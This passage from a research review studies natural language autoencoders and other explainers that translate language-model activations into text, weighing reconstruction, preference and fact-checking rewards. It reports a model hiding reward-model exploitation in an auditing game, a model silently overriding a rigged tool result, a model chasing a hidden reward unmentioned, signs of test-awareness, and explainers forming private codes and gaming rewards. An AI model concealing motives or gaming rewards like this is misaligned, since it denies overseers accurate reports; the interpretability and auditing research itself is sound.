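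No one yet knows what share of an oracle's errors would come from preference tuning, but the error rate is already high before tuning, as the secret-word results of Torrielli and colleagues show. If an oracle's answers about a single activation are as mixed in accuracy as its answers overall, tuning on ratings could greatly raise or lower its accuracy.

Bauer and colleagues tried tuning an oracle on preferences with DPO, using a language model as the judge. They wanted the oracle to follow instructions better and give fewer vague or invented answers. The results were unstable, and the oracle often collapsed into giving nearly the same answer to every question. Reinforcement learning with a written rubric improved some test scores and lowered others. They think the main obstacle was the judge, which couldn't reliably tell good answers from bad ones even with the rubric. Most of the rubric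 covered qualities a judge can assess by reading the answer, such as whether it is specific, insightful and not obviously wrong. Only one item tested whether the oracle was using the activation, by checking that its answer changed when the activation came from a different context.

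## Explainers trained to reconstruct the activation

Unlike preference tuning, the training of natural language autoencoders (NLAs) rewards an explanation for how well the activation can be recovered from it and does not rate the prose. If readability and faithfulness compete, NLA explanations should become harder to read and more faithful as training goes on. They do become harder to read, but whether they become more faithful depends on the test. They convey more about the activation but still make many false claims about the text.

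### How the training works

Both parts of an NLA, the verbalizer and the reconstructor, start as copies of the target model. The verbalizer receives a fixed prompt to describe an activation, with the activation in place of one token, and writes an explanation of up to about 500 tokens. The reconstructor keeps only the target's layers up to the one that produced the activation. It reads the explanation without the original passage, and a learned map turns its final activation into an estimate of the original activation.

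Fraser-Taliente and colleagues train the two parts to minimize the squared distance between the activation $h$ and the estimate $\hat h(z)$ that the reconstructor produces from the explanation $z$. They track progress with the fraction of variance explained (FVE):

$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|h - \hat h(z)\|^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\|h - \bar h\|^2}$$

Here $\bar h$ is the average activation. If always guessing the average gives a mean squared error of 0.50 and the NLA gives 0.20, the FVE is 0.60.

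Plain copies of the target model can't learn this reliably. The verbalizer has never received an activation as input, so it writes nonsense, and in some early runs the explanations became garbled even as FVE rose. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore give the NLA a warm start. They cut passages off at random points and ask Claude Opus 4.5 to list the four or five features most important to a language model for predicting what comes next. The verbalizer learns to produce Claude's list from the activation at the cut, and the reconstructor learns to produce the activation from the list. This typically brings FVE to 0.3 or 0.4.

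Claude receives the passage but not the activation, so its lists are guesses. Its instructions are to describe what the model must be "thinking about", so an NLA starts out imitating plausible guesses about a model's thoughts. The NLA keeps Claude's style of short paragraphs with topic headings through the rest of training. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that the warm start introduces unknown biases.

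Next, the verbalizer writes explanations of each activation, and reinforcement learning makes the ones that lead to smaller reconstruction errors more likely. The reconstructor trains on the same explanations at the same time. A KL penalty keeps the verbalizer close to its starting version. FVE rises by roughly the same amount each time the number of training steps doubles, and it reached 0.6 to 0.8 in the published NLAs.

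The reconstruction objective doesn't require words to keep their normal meaning. If the verbalizer swapped "dog" and "cat" in everything it wrote, and the reconstructor had learned the same swap, the reconstructions and the FVE would be unchanged. The same is true of any one-to-one recoding of texts. The verbalizer keeps writing ordinary English because the warm start begins with it and the KL penalty discourages moving away from it.

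The KL penalty also governs claims that make no difference to the reconstruction. For a fixed reconstructor, the exact solution used earlier for preference tuning gives the ideal verbalizer:

$$p(z\mid h) \propto p_0(z\mid h)\, e^{-\|h - \hat h(z)\|^2/\beta}$$

where $p_0$ is the verbalizer after the warm start. Two explanations with the same error keep their starting odds. If the warm-started verbalizer names Mel Brooks as the host of the awards twice as often as Carl Reiner, and the name doesn't affect the reconstruction, the ideal trained verbalizer will do the same.

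### More informative, worse written

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained NLAs for Claude Haiku 3.5, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6. Nobody knows everything an activation encodes, so they built five tests around information they could expect to find there, such as a user's occupation when the conversation implies it. Scores rose with FVE for all three models, although some gains were small. The NLA for Opus 4.6, for example, improved from 83% to 86% on a classification test. A language model that read the whole input would probably do well on all five tests, so the tests are better for tracking one NLA during training than for showing that NLAs find anything new.

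Writing quality fell steadily over the same period, which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues attribute to the lack of any explicit reward for good writing. Part of the reason may be that grammar contributes little to reconstruction. In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, Hiskias Dingeto altered explanations from a public NLA for the open model Qwen2.5-7B and measured how well the reconstructor could still recover the activation from them, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect reconstruction.

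| Change to the explanation | Reconstruction score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.84 |
| Paraphrase | 0.75 |
| Mask function words, such as "the" and "of" | 0.72 |
| Shuffle the words | 0.32 |
| Mask content words | 0.04 |

Function words take up limited space and add little to the score, so a verbalizer can score higher by replacing them with more nouns and names. Word order affects the score much more, so training favors keeping some structure. The result can be a string of keywords in a sensible order. One explanation from a Qwen NLA describes a passage about weight training as "exercise kinesiotherapy rehabilitation marketing".

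Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested whether clearer prose would carry less information by having explanations rewritten and measuring the FVE again. Paraphrasing the explanations, reordering their points or translating them into French lowered it only slightly. Rewriting for coherence lowered it substantially, and this drop may have grown later in training. But the coherence rewrite also removed contradictory claims, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the drop came from the better prose and how much from the deleted content.

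Contradictory claims can be informative. Suppose an activation points partly towards each of two hosts, $h = 0.8u + 0.6v$, where $u$ and $v$ are perpendicular directions of length 1 for Carl Reiner and Mel Brooks. The reconstructor can at best produce $0.8u$ from a text that names only Reiner, which gives a squared error of 0.36. It might produce $0.7u + 0.7v$ from a text that names both as the host, which gives an error of only 0.02. The second text describes this activation better, even though a reader would find it muddled and a fact-checker would mark one of the names false. An editor or rater who demanded a single consistent story would lose the information about the second host, but could keep it by accepting a hedge such as "Carl Reiner, or possibly Mel Brooks", which is both clear and accurate.

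Informal experiments by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suggest that better reconstruction doesn't have to come with such poor prose. Their reward used the logarithm of the reconstruction error because a few unusually large activations had caused huge errors in early tests. They later scaled all activations to the same length, which made the logarithm unnecessary. Without it, training was slower and chain-of-thought scores were slightly lower, but writing quality and coherence were substantially higher at the same FVE.

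The logarithm may have harmed the prose by making the KL penalty relatively weaker. At an error of 0.2, a small improvement in reconstruction raises the reward about five times as much as it would without the logarithm, while the penalty for drifting from the starting prose is unchanged. If that is the cause, a stronger KL penalty should also improve the writing. Developers can also train for readability directly, for instance by penalizing length.

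### Themes, names and details

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also ran the Opus 4.6 NLA on ordinary text and had Claude Haiku 4.5 check its claims against the source. The text supported 64% of claims about themes, 28% of claims that named a person, place or other entity, and 24% of claims about details such as quotations. For a passage about Korean historical records, the NLA got the subject right but added that the passage referred to the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, a real set of royal annals that the passage didn't mention. If raters couldn't see the passage and preferred specific explanations, training on their preferences would push an NLA towards the kinds of claim that are least often true.

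The share of false claims stayed roughly flat during training. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues note that training might be expected to reduce false claims, because deleting a true claim from an explanation harmed the reconstruction more, on average, than deleting a false one. But deletion compares a claim with no claim, whereas the verbalizer usually has to choose between competing claims. Naming the wrong source may be better for reconstruction than naming none, and almost as good as naming the right one. The reward would then encourage the NLA to name a source but do little to make it name the right one.

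Some claims may be faithful to the activation even though they are false of the text. For example, the model could associate Korean records with the royal annals even though the passage never mentions the annals. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues generally found strong agreement between NLA explanations and the SAE features active at the same point. This agreement supports the explanations' themes more than their specific claims, because SAE features usually capture broader concepts than those in NLA explanations.

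### Starting from false descriptions

If the warm start gives the words their meaning, changing it should change what the NLA writes. In August 2026, researchers tested this on Qwen2.5-7B using Anthropic's released code. They first ended every starting description with "Furthermore, I think that Carthage must be destroyed." Reinforcement learning removed the sentence within the first 100 of about 780 steps. They then asked Claude to work a love of Carthage into its descriptions through metaphors. After 100 steps, 9% of explanations still mentioned Carthage, and after 200 steps, 0.6% did. The NLA was limited to 150 tokens per explanation, so words that didn't help the reconstructor wasted space.

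False descriptions were much harder to remove. The researchers asked Claude to identify the features of each passage and then write something related but false. They trained one NLA from these descriptions and another from normal ones. Claude Opus 4.8 then judged the claims in their explanations of 1,000 new passages, giving partial credit.

| | Normal start | False start |
|---|---|---|
| FVE after the warm start | 0.61 | 0.33 |
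| FVE after reinforcement learning | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| Claims true of the text after the warm start | 21% | 0.08% |
| Claims true of the text after reinforcement learning | 7.6% | 0.7% |

The NLA with the false start reconstructed activations almost as well as the normal one, although over 99% of its claims were false. So a fairly high FVE doesn't guarantee that an NLA's explanations are true. FVE also can't be used to rank NLAs by truthfulness, because the NLA for Opus 4.6 had an FVE of only 0.61, lower than both Qwen NLAs, but far more of its claims were true.

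Most of the reconstruction accuracy may come from a few true words. Claude usually quoted the last words of the passage correctly even when told to invent everything else, and the NLA learned to do so too. Another NLA, trained only on the final paragraph of each description, which is about the last token, reached an FVE of 0.67. The false claims might also help by varying in a regular way with the text. If Claude tends to invent one kind of falsehood about recipes and another about court cases, the reconstructor can learn to tell the two kinds of text apart.

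The normal NLA's fall from 21% to 7.6% conflicts with the flat rate that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found for Claude. The Qwen experiment used a smaller and older target model, less training data and a different judge, and any of these could explain the difference. Neither experiment used human ratings. A researcher who tuned an NLA on ratings while continuing to train it on reconstruction would therefore need to compare it with a second NLA trained on reconstruction alone. Otherwise, the researcher could mistake a decline like the one in Qwen for an effect of the ratings.

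### Which claims the reconstruction depends on

To test individual claims, Dingeto changed one claim at a time in explanations from the public Qwen NLA, replacing it with a false alternative. A claim counts as grounded if the change lowers the reconstruction score by more than a threshold $\tau$:

$$\text{score}(z) - \text{score}(z_{\neg c}) > \tau$$

Here $z_{\neg c}$ is the explanation with claim $c$ changed. Of 1,517 specific claims, 4.2% were grounded at a threshold of 0.02, 2.1% at 0.05 and 1.6% at 0.10. So changing almost any one of these claims would have left the NLA's reward nearly the same.

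For this test to work, each edit had to change a single claim and nothing else. Only 68% of one language model's edits did this, and the oversized edits made claims look about seven times as grounded as they were. Dingeto then switched to a model whose edits were valid 99% of the time.

The figure of about 2% is a lower bound because the test misses some grounded claims. In a control where the activation was known to encode a topic, a related test detected that topic only 28% of the time. If the test missed specific claims equally often, the true share at the middle threshold would be about 7.5%. This correction is rough because specific facts may be easier or harder to detect than topics.

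Much of the missing detail was probably not in the activation. Dingeto trained simple classifiers, called probes, to read information directly from the activations. After correction for chance, the probes recovered specific facts in about 6% of cases and the general meaning in about 18%. A faithful NLA would therefore often have to leave out details or mark them as guesses. The reconstruction reward does little to encourage either, because a wrong detail barely lowers it.

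Dingeto tried to fix this by training the verbalizer on a reward for grounding, measured clause by clause. One version trained on only the best samples, and another used reinforcement learning. Both raised the reward, but the share of grounded claims in the separate audit hardly moved from 2.1%, ending at 2.5% and 2.0%. The verbalizer had learned to merge and rearrange sentences, which changed the units that the reward counted. The same kind of gap between a proxy and its target appears when people's ratings are the proxy.

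Choosing among finished explanations didn't help much either. When a judge picked the most truthful of five samples, the share of false claims fell only from 74.7% to 68.8%. Preference pairs made from such samples would contain few accurate explanations for an NLA to learn from, even if the raters made no mistakes.

### Private codes

The public NLA mostly invents details that the activation lacks. Dingeto found a different problem in small models trained on artificial stories, where a program can determine exactly which facts each activation could contain. Each story followed a template with a name, a place, an object, an activity and an ending. The NLA read the activation after the first three had appeared but before the last two.

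In one story, Mia is in a forest with a compass. The NLA described her at a market with a mirror, yet the reconstruction score was still 0.94. Changing "mirror" to another object lowered the score by 0.11, so the reconstructor was using the word even though the story has no mirror. Dingeto calls this a private code. The verbalizer and reconstructor had learned to use false wording that carried useful information about the activation. Such codes developed in all five runs with standard training.

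Replacing the reconstructor exposes these codes. Dingeto trained an independent one that had never seen the NLA's explanations. The share of coded claims that were grounded fell from 53–89% with the original reconstructor, depending on the run and the type of fact, to 8–23% with the independent one. True claims remained grounded, so the drop wasn't simply due to a worse reconstructor.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found little evidence of hidden codes in the Claude NLAs, since paraphrasing and translation barely lowered FVE. Those tests can detect a code that depends on exact wording or the order of points. They are less suited to detecting a code in the meaning of a false claim, because a good paraphrase of "she carries a mirror" still mentions a mirror. An independent reconstructor would be a better test. However, the stories came from tiny models with a small vocabulary, and it is unknown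 whether large NLAs develop such codes.

Human ratings might actually help here, because a rater who could read the story would reject "mirror", whereas the reconstruction reward encourages it.

### Training the target model

Since changes to the explainer hadn't solved the problem, Dingeto changed the target model. The method, called RECAP, attaches simple linear predictors to the target's activations during training. Each predictor tries to recover a chosen kind of information, such as which words appeared recently in the text. The target then minimizes

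$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{language}} + w\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{predictors}}$$

where the first term is the ordinary loss for predicting text and $w$ sets the weight of the second. This pushes the target to keep the chosen information in a form that is easy to read. Dingeto never used the predictors themselves to judge success, in case they and the target had adapted to each other, but fitted new probes afterwards.

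With the artificial stories, new NLAs then almost always gave the chosen facts correctly, and no private codes appeared. The target's prediction loss rose by only 0.001 nats. But the NLAs still made up the activity and the ending, which the activation couldn't contain.

The gain was smaller in Pythia-160M, a small language model trained on real text. An NLA stated recent words correctly 44% of the time after RECAP, compared with 6% for a control model. When a probe recovered the same share of the words as the NLA, about 80% of its answers were correct. So the information was present in the activations, but the NLA put only part of it into words. Using a larger reconstructor or rewarding the truth directly didn't close the gap.

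RECAP covers only the information that a developer chooses in advance, and it gave no advantage for words outside the chosen list. Most of its benefit also disappeared within 250 steps when Dingeto continued to train Pythia without the predictors, although using them at every tenth step preserved much of it. Information that a probe can read may play no part in the model's behavior, and in Dingeto's tests, altering the activations barely changed what the model did. RECAP can therefore make some claims about an activation easier to check, but claims about how the model uses that activation still need other evidence.

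One of Dingeto's experiments is directly relevant to preference tuning. An adversary replaced a true word in an explanation with the false word that gave the highest reconstruction score. This avoided about 87% of the drop in score that a random false word caused. In the model trained with RECAP, a probe still separated true words from the adversary's false ones with an AUROC of 0.95, but in the control model the probe performed at chance.

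Human raters could have a similar effect without any intent to deceive. If a developer adds ratings to an NLA's reward, tuning can amplify raters' slight preference for "Mel Brooks" over "Carl Reiner", as in the earlier example, until nearly every explanation names Brooks. If both names give the same reconstruction error, this change doesn't affect FVE, so a developer who monitored FVE for harm from the ratings wouldn't detect it.

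### Using explanations that are often wrong

Anthropic advises reading NLA explanations for their themes and confirming findings by other methods before fully trusting them. Its researchers also give more weight to claims that recur. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran the NLA on the last ten tokens of a passage, claims that appeared at several positions were more likely to be true. This is similar to estimating an oracle's confidence from agreement between its samples, except that the samples here come from neighboring activations.

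A case from the audit of Claude Opus 4.6 shows the advice in use. A user asked the model to calculate a sum by running code. The researchers had rigged the tool to return 492, but the model reported the correct answer, 491, without mentioning the discrepancy. The NLA explanations suggested that the model had worked out 491 in advance. They also mentioned deception, but only at the token where the model gave its answer, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took this as a sign that the model had noticed the mismatch, not that it had planned to deceive. The researchers then traced the computation with SAE features and found that the model had indeed computed the answer early and relied on it more than on the tool's result.

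Some claims about a model's thinking also pass a causal test. When Opus 4.6 was completing a couplet about a carrot, NLA explanations at the end of the first line suggested that it planned to rhyme with "rabbit". Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed the explanation's references to rabbits into references to mice, ran both versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the two results to the model's activation. At sufficient strength, this removed "rabbit" from the endings, and "mouse" or "house" became the most common replacements. However, the intervention worked cleanly only about half the time.

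A second intervention makes it less likely that the edit simply promoted a word. The prompt offered a reward for even numbers while the user asked for an odd one, and Opus 4.6 usually gave an even number without mentioning the reward. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the explanations and adding the resulting difference to the activation led to more odd answers than a random change. But the original behavior was fragile, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues couldn't reproduce it through Claude's public interface.

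NLAs can also help find a theme that nobody has mentioned. In an auditing game, developers trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 to exploit known biases of reward models, for example by putting chocolate in recipes, and to conceal this. An AI agent had to discover the motive behind the odd behaviors. Anthropic reports that, without access to the training data, the agent succeeded 12% to 15% of the time with an NLA and less than 3% of the time without one, even when it had other interpretability tools.

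Most of the audits with an NLA therefore still failed. With an NLA, the agent didn't find significantly more of the odd behaviors, but it was better at connecting them to a common motive. That may explain why NLAs helped here and not in the CHIVE experiments, where a predictor had to identify which specific edit would change a model's answer.

The successes are weaker evidence that the explanations were faithful to the activations. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues started the NLA from the model under investigation, so the NLA's weights already contained information about the reward-model biases. The verbalizer could have drawn some of that information from its weights rather than from the activation, much as oracles supply facts that the target never learned. The source matters to someone who wants to know what the model was representing at a particular moment, though it may not matter to an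 auditor looking for a lead.

Evidence about whether Claude suspects it is being tested has a similar limit. Anthropic reports that NLA explanations contained signs of this suspicion in 16% of runs of a safety test about destructive coding, although Claude never wrote that it suspected a test. The figure was 26% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems, and below 1% in ordinary conversations on claude.ai. The rates tended to fall when researchers made the tests more realistic. But Fraser-Taliente and colleagues counted a run if any of 50 sampled explanations mentioned testing, so the percentages depend on how many explanations they sampled. They recommend using the percentages to compare tests, not to estimate how strongly the model believes it is being tested.

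The compute that NLAs require also limits how often anyone can check for repeated themes. An NLA writes hundreds of tokens for each activation, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found it impractical to cover every token of a transcript longer than about ten thousand tokens. The training that raised FVE from 0.38 to 0.71 for Gemma-3-27B took a day and a half on 16 high-end graphics processors.

Anthropic has nevertheless moved towards tools of this kind. In December 2026, Lindsey reported that the company's interpretability team was putting less effort into fully explaining how models work and more into uses that could improve safety within 18 months. Translating activations into text had proved easier than explaining the mechanisms in full, and Anthropic now uses such tools as the basis for monitors in production. The team doesn't yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of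 defense.

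## Preferences and rewards built from measured fidelity

In the experiments closest to the question, developers tune activation explainers for measured accuracy instead of human ratings. The results show how this affects the explainers' prose.

### Recovering the source text

Zhao and colleagues call their explainer an inverter, because it reconstructs the source text from one activation. The texts were at most 64 tokens long and came from six kinds of source, including Wikipedia, news and requests to chatbots. The reward combined the judge's grades for the gist and detail answers, $G$ and $D$, with the name-and-number F1, $A$:

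$$R = 0.35\,G + 0.35\,D + 0.30\,A$$

The inverter generated eight candidate texts for each activation. The candidate with the highest reward became the preferred text and the one with the lowest became the rejected text, provided that their rewards differed by more than 0.2 and the preferred text's F1 was at least as high as the rejected text's. Zhao and colleagues did not allow a candidate to be the preferred text if at least half of its four-word sequences were repeats. They tuned the inverter on these pairs with DPO, used the tuned inverter to build new pairs, and repeated the process for up to six rounds.

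The table shows the results for a Qwen3-4B inverter reading activations from Llama 3.1 8B.

| | Before DPO | After 1 round | After 4 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gist score | 0.346 | 0.443 | 0.625 |
| Detail score | 0.433 | 0.501 | 0.623 |
| Average of the two | 0.389 | 0.472 | 0.624 |
| Heavily repetitive texts | 1.5% | 10.8% | 36.6% |
| Average length in words | 29 | 41 | 48 |

Four rounds of tuning raised Mistral-Small-24B's average score for explaining its own activations from 0.473 to 0.587, compared with 0.492 for the best earlier method. The share of heavily repetitive explanations also rose, from 0.3% to 55.5%. Nobody rated the texts for readability, but a text that keeps repeating its own phrases is hard to follow. Tuning therefore made the explanations more informative but harder to read, the opposite of what people suspect human ratings would do.

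The training did nothing to encourage good writing except bar heavily repetitive texts from winning. A text just under the repetition limit could still win, and each new round started from an inverter that already repeated itself more. Longer texts may also have helped by giving the question-answering model more material.

Repetition can eventually reduce accuracy too. When Llama read its own final-layer activations, one round of DPO lowered its detail score on Wikipedia passages. About 13% of the texts had become heavily repetitive, and they accounted for about 70% of the drop.

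The same model, Qwen3-32B, answered and graded the questions in both training and the main test, so the inverter may have learned to suit that model. A separate test on harmful requests reduces this concern because GPT-4.1-mini graded the answers, although Qwen3-32B still wrote them. For Llama reading its own activations, the score for identifying what the user wanted rose from 0.64 to 0.77 after DPO. One user asked about taking a newly discovered herb that supposedly cured every illness. Before DPO, the inverter wrote about a supplement called NeuroBoost, which the user never mentioned. After DPO, it gave a vaguer but accurate description, about whether to trust a new health product.

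### What the reward leaves out

Zhao and colleagues compared different rewards in a smaller experiment, in which Qwen3-4B read its own activations and had one round of training.

| Training | Gist | Detail | Names and numbers (F1) | Heavily repetitive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None after the starting version | 0.254 | 0.335 | 0.232 | 0.8% |
| DPO, gist reward | 0.363 | 0.422 | 0.201 | 3.1% |
| DPO, name-and-number reward | 0.249 | 0.338 | 0.242 | 1.2% |
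| DPO, combined reward | 0.334 | 0.403 | 0.228 | 4.6% |
| Fine-tuning on the preferred texts only | 0.257 | 0.344 | 0.245 | 0.6% |

Rewarding gist alone made the inverter better at conveying the subject but worse at names and numbers. In the control in the last row, the inverter learned to imitate the texts preferred under the combined reward without seeing the rejected ones. Its gist and detail scores hardly changed, so most of the improvement came from the contrast between preferred and rejected texts. The increase in repetition also came with that contrast.

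Zhao and colleagues also tested the Llama inverter on 250 one-sentence summaries of patient notes, a kind of text it hadn't been trained on. They compared it with three explainers trained to answer questions about activations.

| Explainer | Invented name | Correct name | Age within 2 years | Correct sex | Chief complaint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three question-trained explainers | 87–99% | 1–9% | 32–39% | 99–100% | 0.46–0.52 |
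| Inverter before DPO | 6% | 0% | 49% | 96% | 0.38 |
| Inverter after 4 rounds | 10% | 3% | 27% | 70% | 0.51 |
| Answers without any text | 0% | 0% | 20% | 70% | 0.11 |

The rate of invented names was even lower before DPO, so preference tuning doesn't explain why it is low. The likely reason is the task, since a question-trained explainer asked for a patient's name nearly always gives one, while an inverter can write "a 45 year old female" and leave the name out.

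DPO improved the inverter's descriptions of patients' complaints, but the inverter stopped recovering some facts it had recovered before. After tuning, its texts were no better for determining a patient's sex than no text at all. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the reward seldom depended on such facts. The prose also got worse. The tuned inverter's description of a 17-year-old with chest pain included "symptoms of painless symptoms, fever, and symptoms consistent with symptoms."

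### Preferences from a feature's activations

He and colleagues tuned explainers of SAE features with a reward that doesn't need a judge. They started from the instruction-tuned version of each target model and trained it to imitate existing descriptions from Neuronpedia. The explainer then wrote six candidate descriptions of each new feature. With four generated texts per candidate, the score of a description $e$ is the strongest activation that any of its texts produces:

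$$s(e) = \max_{t \in T(e)} a(t)$$

Here $T(e)$ is the set of four texts and $a(t)$ is the feature's activation on text $t$. The rejected description was usually the highest-scoring one among those that scored at least 15% lower than the preferred description, so the two scores were often close. Both descriptions came from the same explainer and were probably about equally fluent, so DPO could learn little from the pair except what made the feature respond.

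He and colleagues tested the result on two layers in each of three target models. The first three columns of the table below show averages across those six settings. Generative accuracy is the share of texts written from the description that activate the feature to at least half of its highest recorded activation. The input score is the share of features that respond more to texts fitting the description than to unrelated texts. The output score is the accuracy on the steering test described earlier, where guessing would give 33%.

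| Source of the description | Generative accuracy | Input score | Output score | People's correct choices out of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation oracle | 23.4% | 49.7% | 60.2% | 31.7 |
| Neuronpedia's default | 27.4% | 57.3% | 59.2% | 31.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 43.0% | 68.2% | 62.2% | 40.7 |
| GPT-5 | 40.5% | 70.6% | 62.5% | 37.3 |
| Tuned explainer | 48.6% | 73.5% | 67.1% | 43.7 |

Generative accuracy is similar to the training reward, so the last two columns are better evidence. In the human test, three people read a description and chose which of two similar texts activated the feature. The tuned explainer's lead over Claude's descriptions could be chance with so few people, but its lead over Neuronpedia's default is large. In this case, tuning on a measurement produced descriptions that people could use more accurately. He and colleagues didn't ask which descriptions people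 preferred.

DPO produced much of the improvement. In one layer of Llama 3.1 8B, the first round raised the input score by 20 points and the output score by 5, and the second round raised both further. The descriptions also became more specific. At first, the explainer described one feature as "references to naval ships and their specifications", and none of the texts written from that description activated the feature. After two rounds, it described the building and commissioning of ships, particularly Royal Navy ships, and their cancellation or fate, and every text written from the new description activated the feature.

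Another example shows the reward's strength and a possible problem with it. Neuronpedia described a Gemma feature as coding syntax related to web development, but text written to match that description did not activate it. The tuned explainer identified the programming language Dart and listed several of its components, including `dart:core`, `Zone`, `async` and `Future`. A sentence containing all four reached an activation of 136, compared with a previous recorded maximum of 81 for that feature. He and colleagues take this as a sign of precision. But the sentence may have scored so highly because it combined many triggers, and some of the listed components may not contribute to the activation. The reward doesn't penalize a description for including such components.

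Taking the maximum also makes the reward lenient towards descriptions that are too broad. If each text has a probability $p$ of activating the feature, at least one of four does so with probability

$$1 - (1-p)^4$$

In the earlier example of a feature that responds to "stop" only after "don't" or "won't", the description "the word *stop*" produced activating texts 25% of the time. Four texts written from that description would have a 68% chance of including at least one that activates the feature. If activation is all or nothing, the description would then tie with the correct one, and the explainer would learn nothing from the pair. Averaging the four activations would distinguish the two descriptions more reliably.

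The reward also doesn't measure a feature's effect on what the target model writes. He and colleagues varied the number of candidates per feature from 2 to 6 to 10, which in effect increased the pressure to find a high-scoring description. Generative accuracy rose with each increase, while the output score fell. They conclude that descriptions optimized strictly for maximum activation capture less of a feature's broader meaning. They chose six candidates as a compromise.

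### Checking names against the text

For an NLA, a developer can instead check claims against the text that produced the activation. In July 2026, a researcher tried the simplest version of this with an NLA for Qwen 3.6-27B. The reward kept the reconstruction term and added a fact-checking score:

$$g = \frac{\text{names and numbers in the explanation that also appear in the source}}{\text{all names and numbers in the explanation}}$$

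Over 800 training steps, $g$ rose from 0.124 to 0.417 on new text, while FVE barely changed (0.413 to 0.419). Ten language-model judges preferred explanations from the new version 83.6% of the time. The earlier reconstruction training had more than doubled FVE, but the same judges preferred the explanations produced after it to those from before only 54.5% of the time, which could be chance. The judges' preferences don't separate accuracy from readability, but they suggest that the added reward didn't make the writing worse.

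String matching is easy to exploit. In the awards example, the explanation that wrongly names Mel Brooks has two correct items out of three and scores 0.67, while the version with Carl Reiner scores 1. But "an awards ceremony in 2002" also scores 1 because its only number is correct. The score measures precision without recall, so an NLA can raise it by leaving out everything except a few safe names, such as those in the last words it read. Zhao and colleagues' F1 doesn't have this weakness, since it also counts names in the source that the explanation misses. Neither score checks how the names relate to each other, so an explanation that correctly names Reiner but calls him a prize winner would lose no points.

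The score can also penalize a faithful explanation. In the Dallas example, the activation may encode Texas, which does not appear in the prompt, so string matching would count "Texas" as an error. The reconstruction term would still reward the word if it helped recover the activation, but the fact-checking term would penalize it.

### A judge that reads the source

A language model can check claims that string matching misses. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, added a judge, Claude Opus 4.8, to the training of NLAs for Qwen3-8B. The judge read the text up to the activation and four continuations, then scored each explanation from 1 to 9 for accuracy. Its instructions were to give high credit for specific, correct claims, almost none for vague ones, and heavy penalties for errors.

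NLAs trained with the judge throughout training made fewer false claims, apparently because they were vaguer and more hedged. One source text was a notice about a Korean language event that offered Cornell gift cards. The ordinary NLA placed the event at UC Berkeley and Loyola Chicago. The NLA trained with the judge described an academic event about Korean language or culture, probably at a university. This description is more accurate but omits the institution, and the rest of the explanation was no easier to read than the ordinary NLA's.

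A heavy penalty for errors can make vagueness the best strategy, even though the instructions were supposed to discourage it. Suppose an NLA has a 30% chance of naming the right university, and the reward is +1 for a right name and -1 for a wrong one. Naming a university then has an expected value of $0.3 - 0.7 = -0.4$, so the NLA should leave it out. That is also the faithful choice if the activation doesn't identify the university, but an NLA may learn to leave out details that the activation does contain.

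Bazzani and Mossing got better results when they trained as usual for 500 steps and added the judge only for a further 50. The accuracy of checkable claims improved substantially, and a vagueness score rose only from 3.2 to 3.6. Claude Opus 4.8 provided both the training reward and the accuracy measure, so a different judge might find a smaller gain.

After training with the judge, the NLAs did clearly worse on only one test, which adds a concept to the target model's activations and checks whether the NLA mentions it. This is probably because the concept is in the activation but not in the text, so a judge that reads the text would usually mark any mention of it as false. Training on ratings from humans who see the source text could have the same effect, making an explainer more accurate about the text but less likely to report something unexpected in the activation.

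The judge's instructions gave no reward or penalty for claims about the model's inner state, because the judge couldn't check them. The earlier theoretical example suggested that errors might shift towards such claims, but Bazzani and Mossing didn't measure whether they did. The judge also gave low scores to garbled text, because it had to understand a claim to verify it. A reward for accuracy can therefore partly protect readability if the judge has to read the explanation.

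### Why false names can still help the reconstruction

The researcher who tested the fact-checking reward also studied which words the reconstruction depends on. In 400 explanations, replacing all names, numbers and quotations with others of the same kind lowered FVE by 0.219 on average. Rewriting the topics and style but keeping the names lowered it by only 0.072. About 90% of the specific claims were false, so the reconstructor must have gotten useful information from false details.

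This seems to contradict *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, in which only about 2% of specific claims affected the reconstruction by more than the middle threshold. But that audit changed one claim at a time, while the entity swap changed them all. If one detail changes in an explanation that mentions Bing Maps, Redmond and several others, the rest still point to Microsoft's maps. The swap replaced Bing Maps with Stripe Payment and also changed the location, so the explanation no longer pointed to maps.

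Suppose an explanation has ten names, and changing each one shifts the reconstruction by the same amount in the same direction, starting from the best possible reconstruction. Squared error grows with the square of the total shift, so changing all ten adds 100 times as much error as changing one. A total loss of 0.219 would then mean a loss of about 0.002 for a single name, far below the audit's lowest threshold of 0.02. If the shifts were in unrelated directions, the losses would add, so each name would account for about 0.022, just above that threshold. The comparison is rough because the two tests used different scales and mostly different models, but both results can be true.

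False names can still convey the right gist. An explanation that says "James" when the text says "Mike" correctly implies that the text mentions a man with a common English name. A rater who rejected every explanation with a wrong name might therefore reject some of the most informative ones. However, the fact-checking experiment suggests that the NLA doesn't need the false names, because FVE stayed the same as more names became correct.

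### Shorter explanations at little cost

None of these rewards was designed mainly to improve readability. A length penalty improves it directly, at least by making explanations more concise. In an experiment on NLAs for Qwen3-8B, the researcher reduced the reward by a fixed amount, $\lambda$, for each token in the explanation. With $\lambda = 0.002$, a 20-token sentence has to improve the reconstruction reward by at least 0.04 to be worth including.

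| Penalty per token ($\lambda$) | Change in length | Change in FVE |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | −28% | +0.007 |
| 0.002 | about −40% | −0.015 |

Much of a normal NLA explanation therefore contributes little to the reconstruction. The experiment didn't distinguish whether the penalty removed unnecessary claims or just made the wording terser. A mistake left the reconstructor untrained during reinforcement learning, but repeating two of the settings with the mistake fixed gave similar results.

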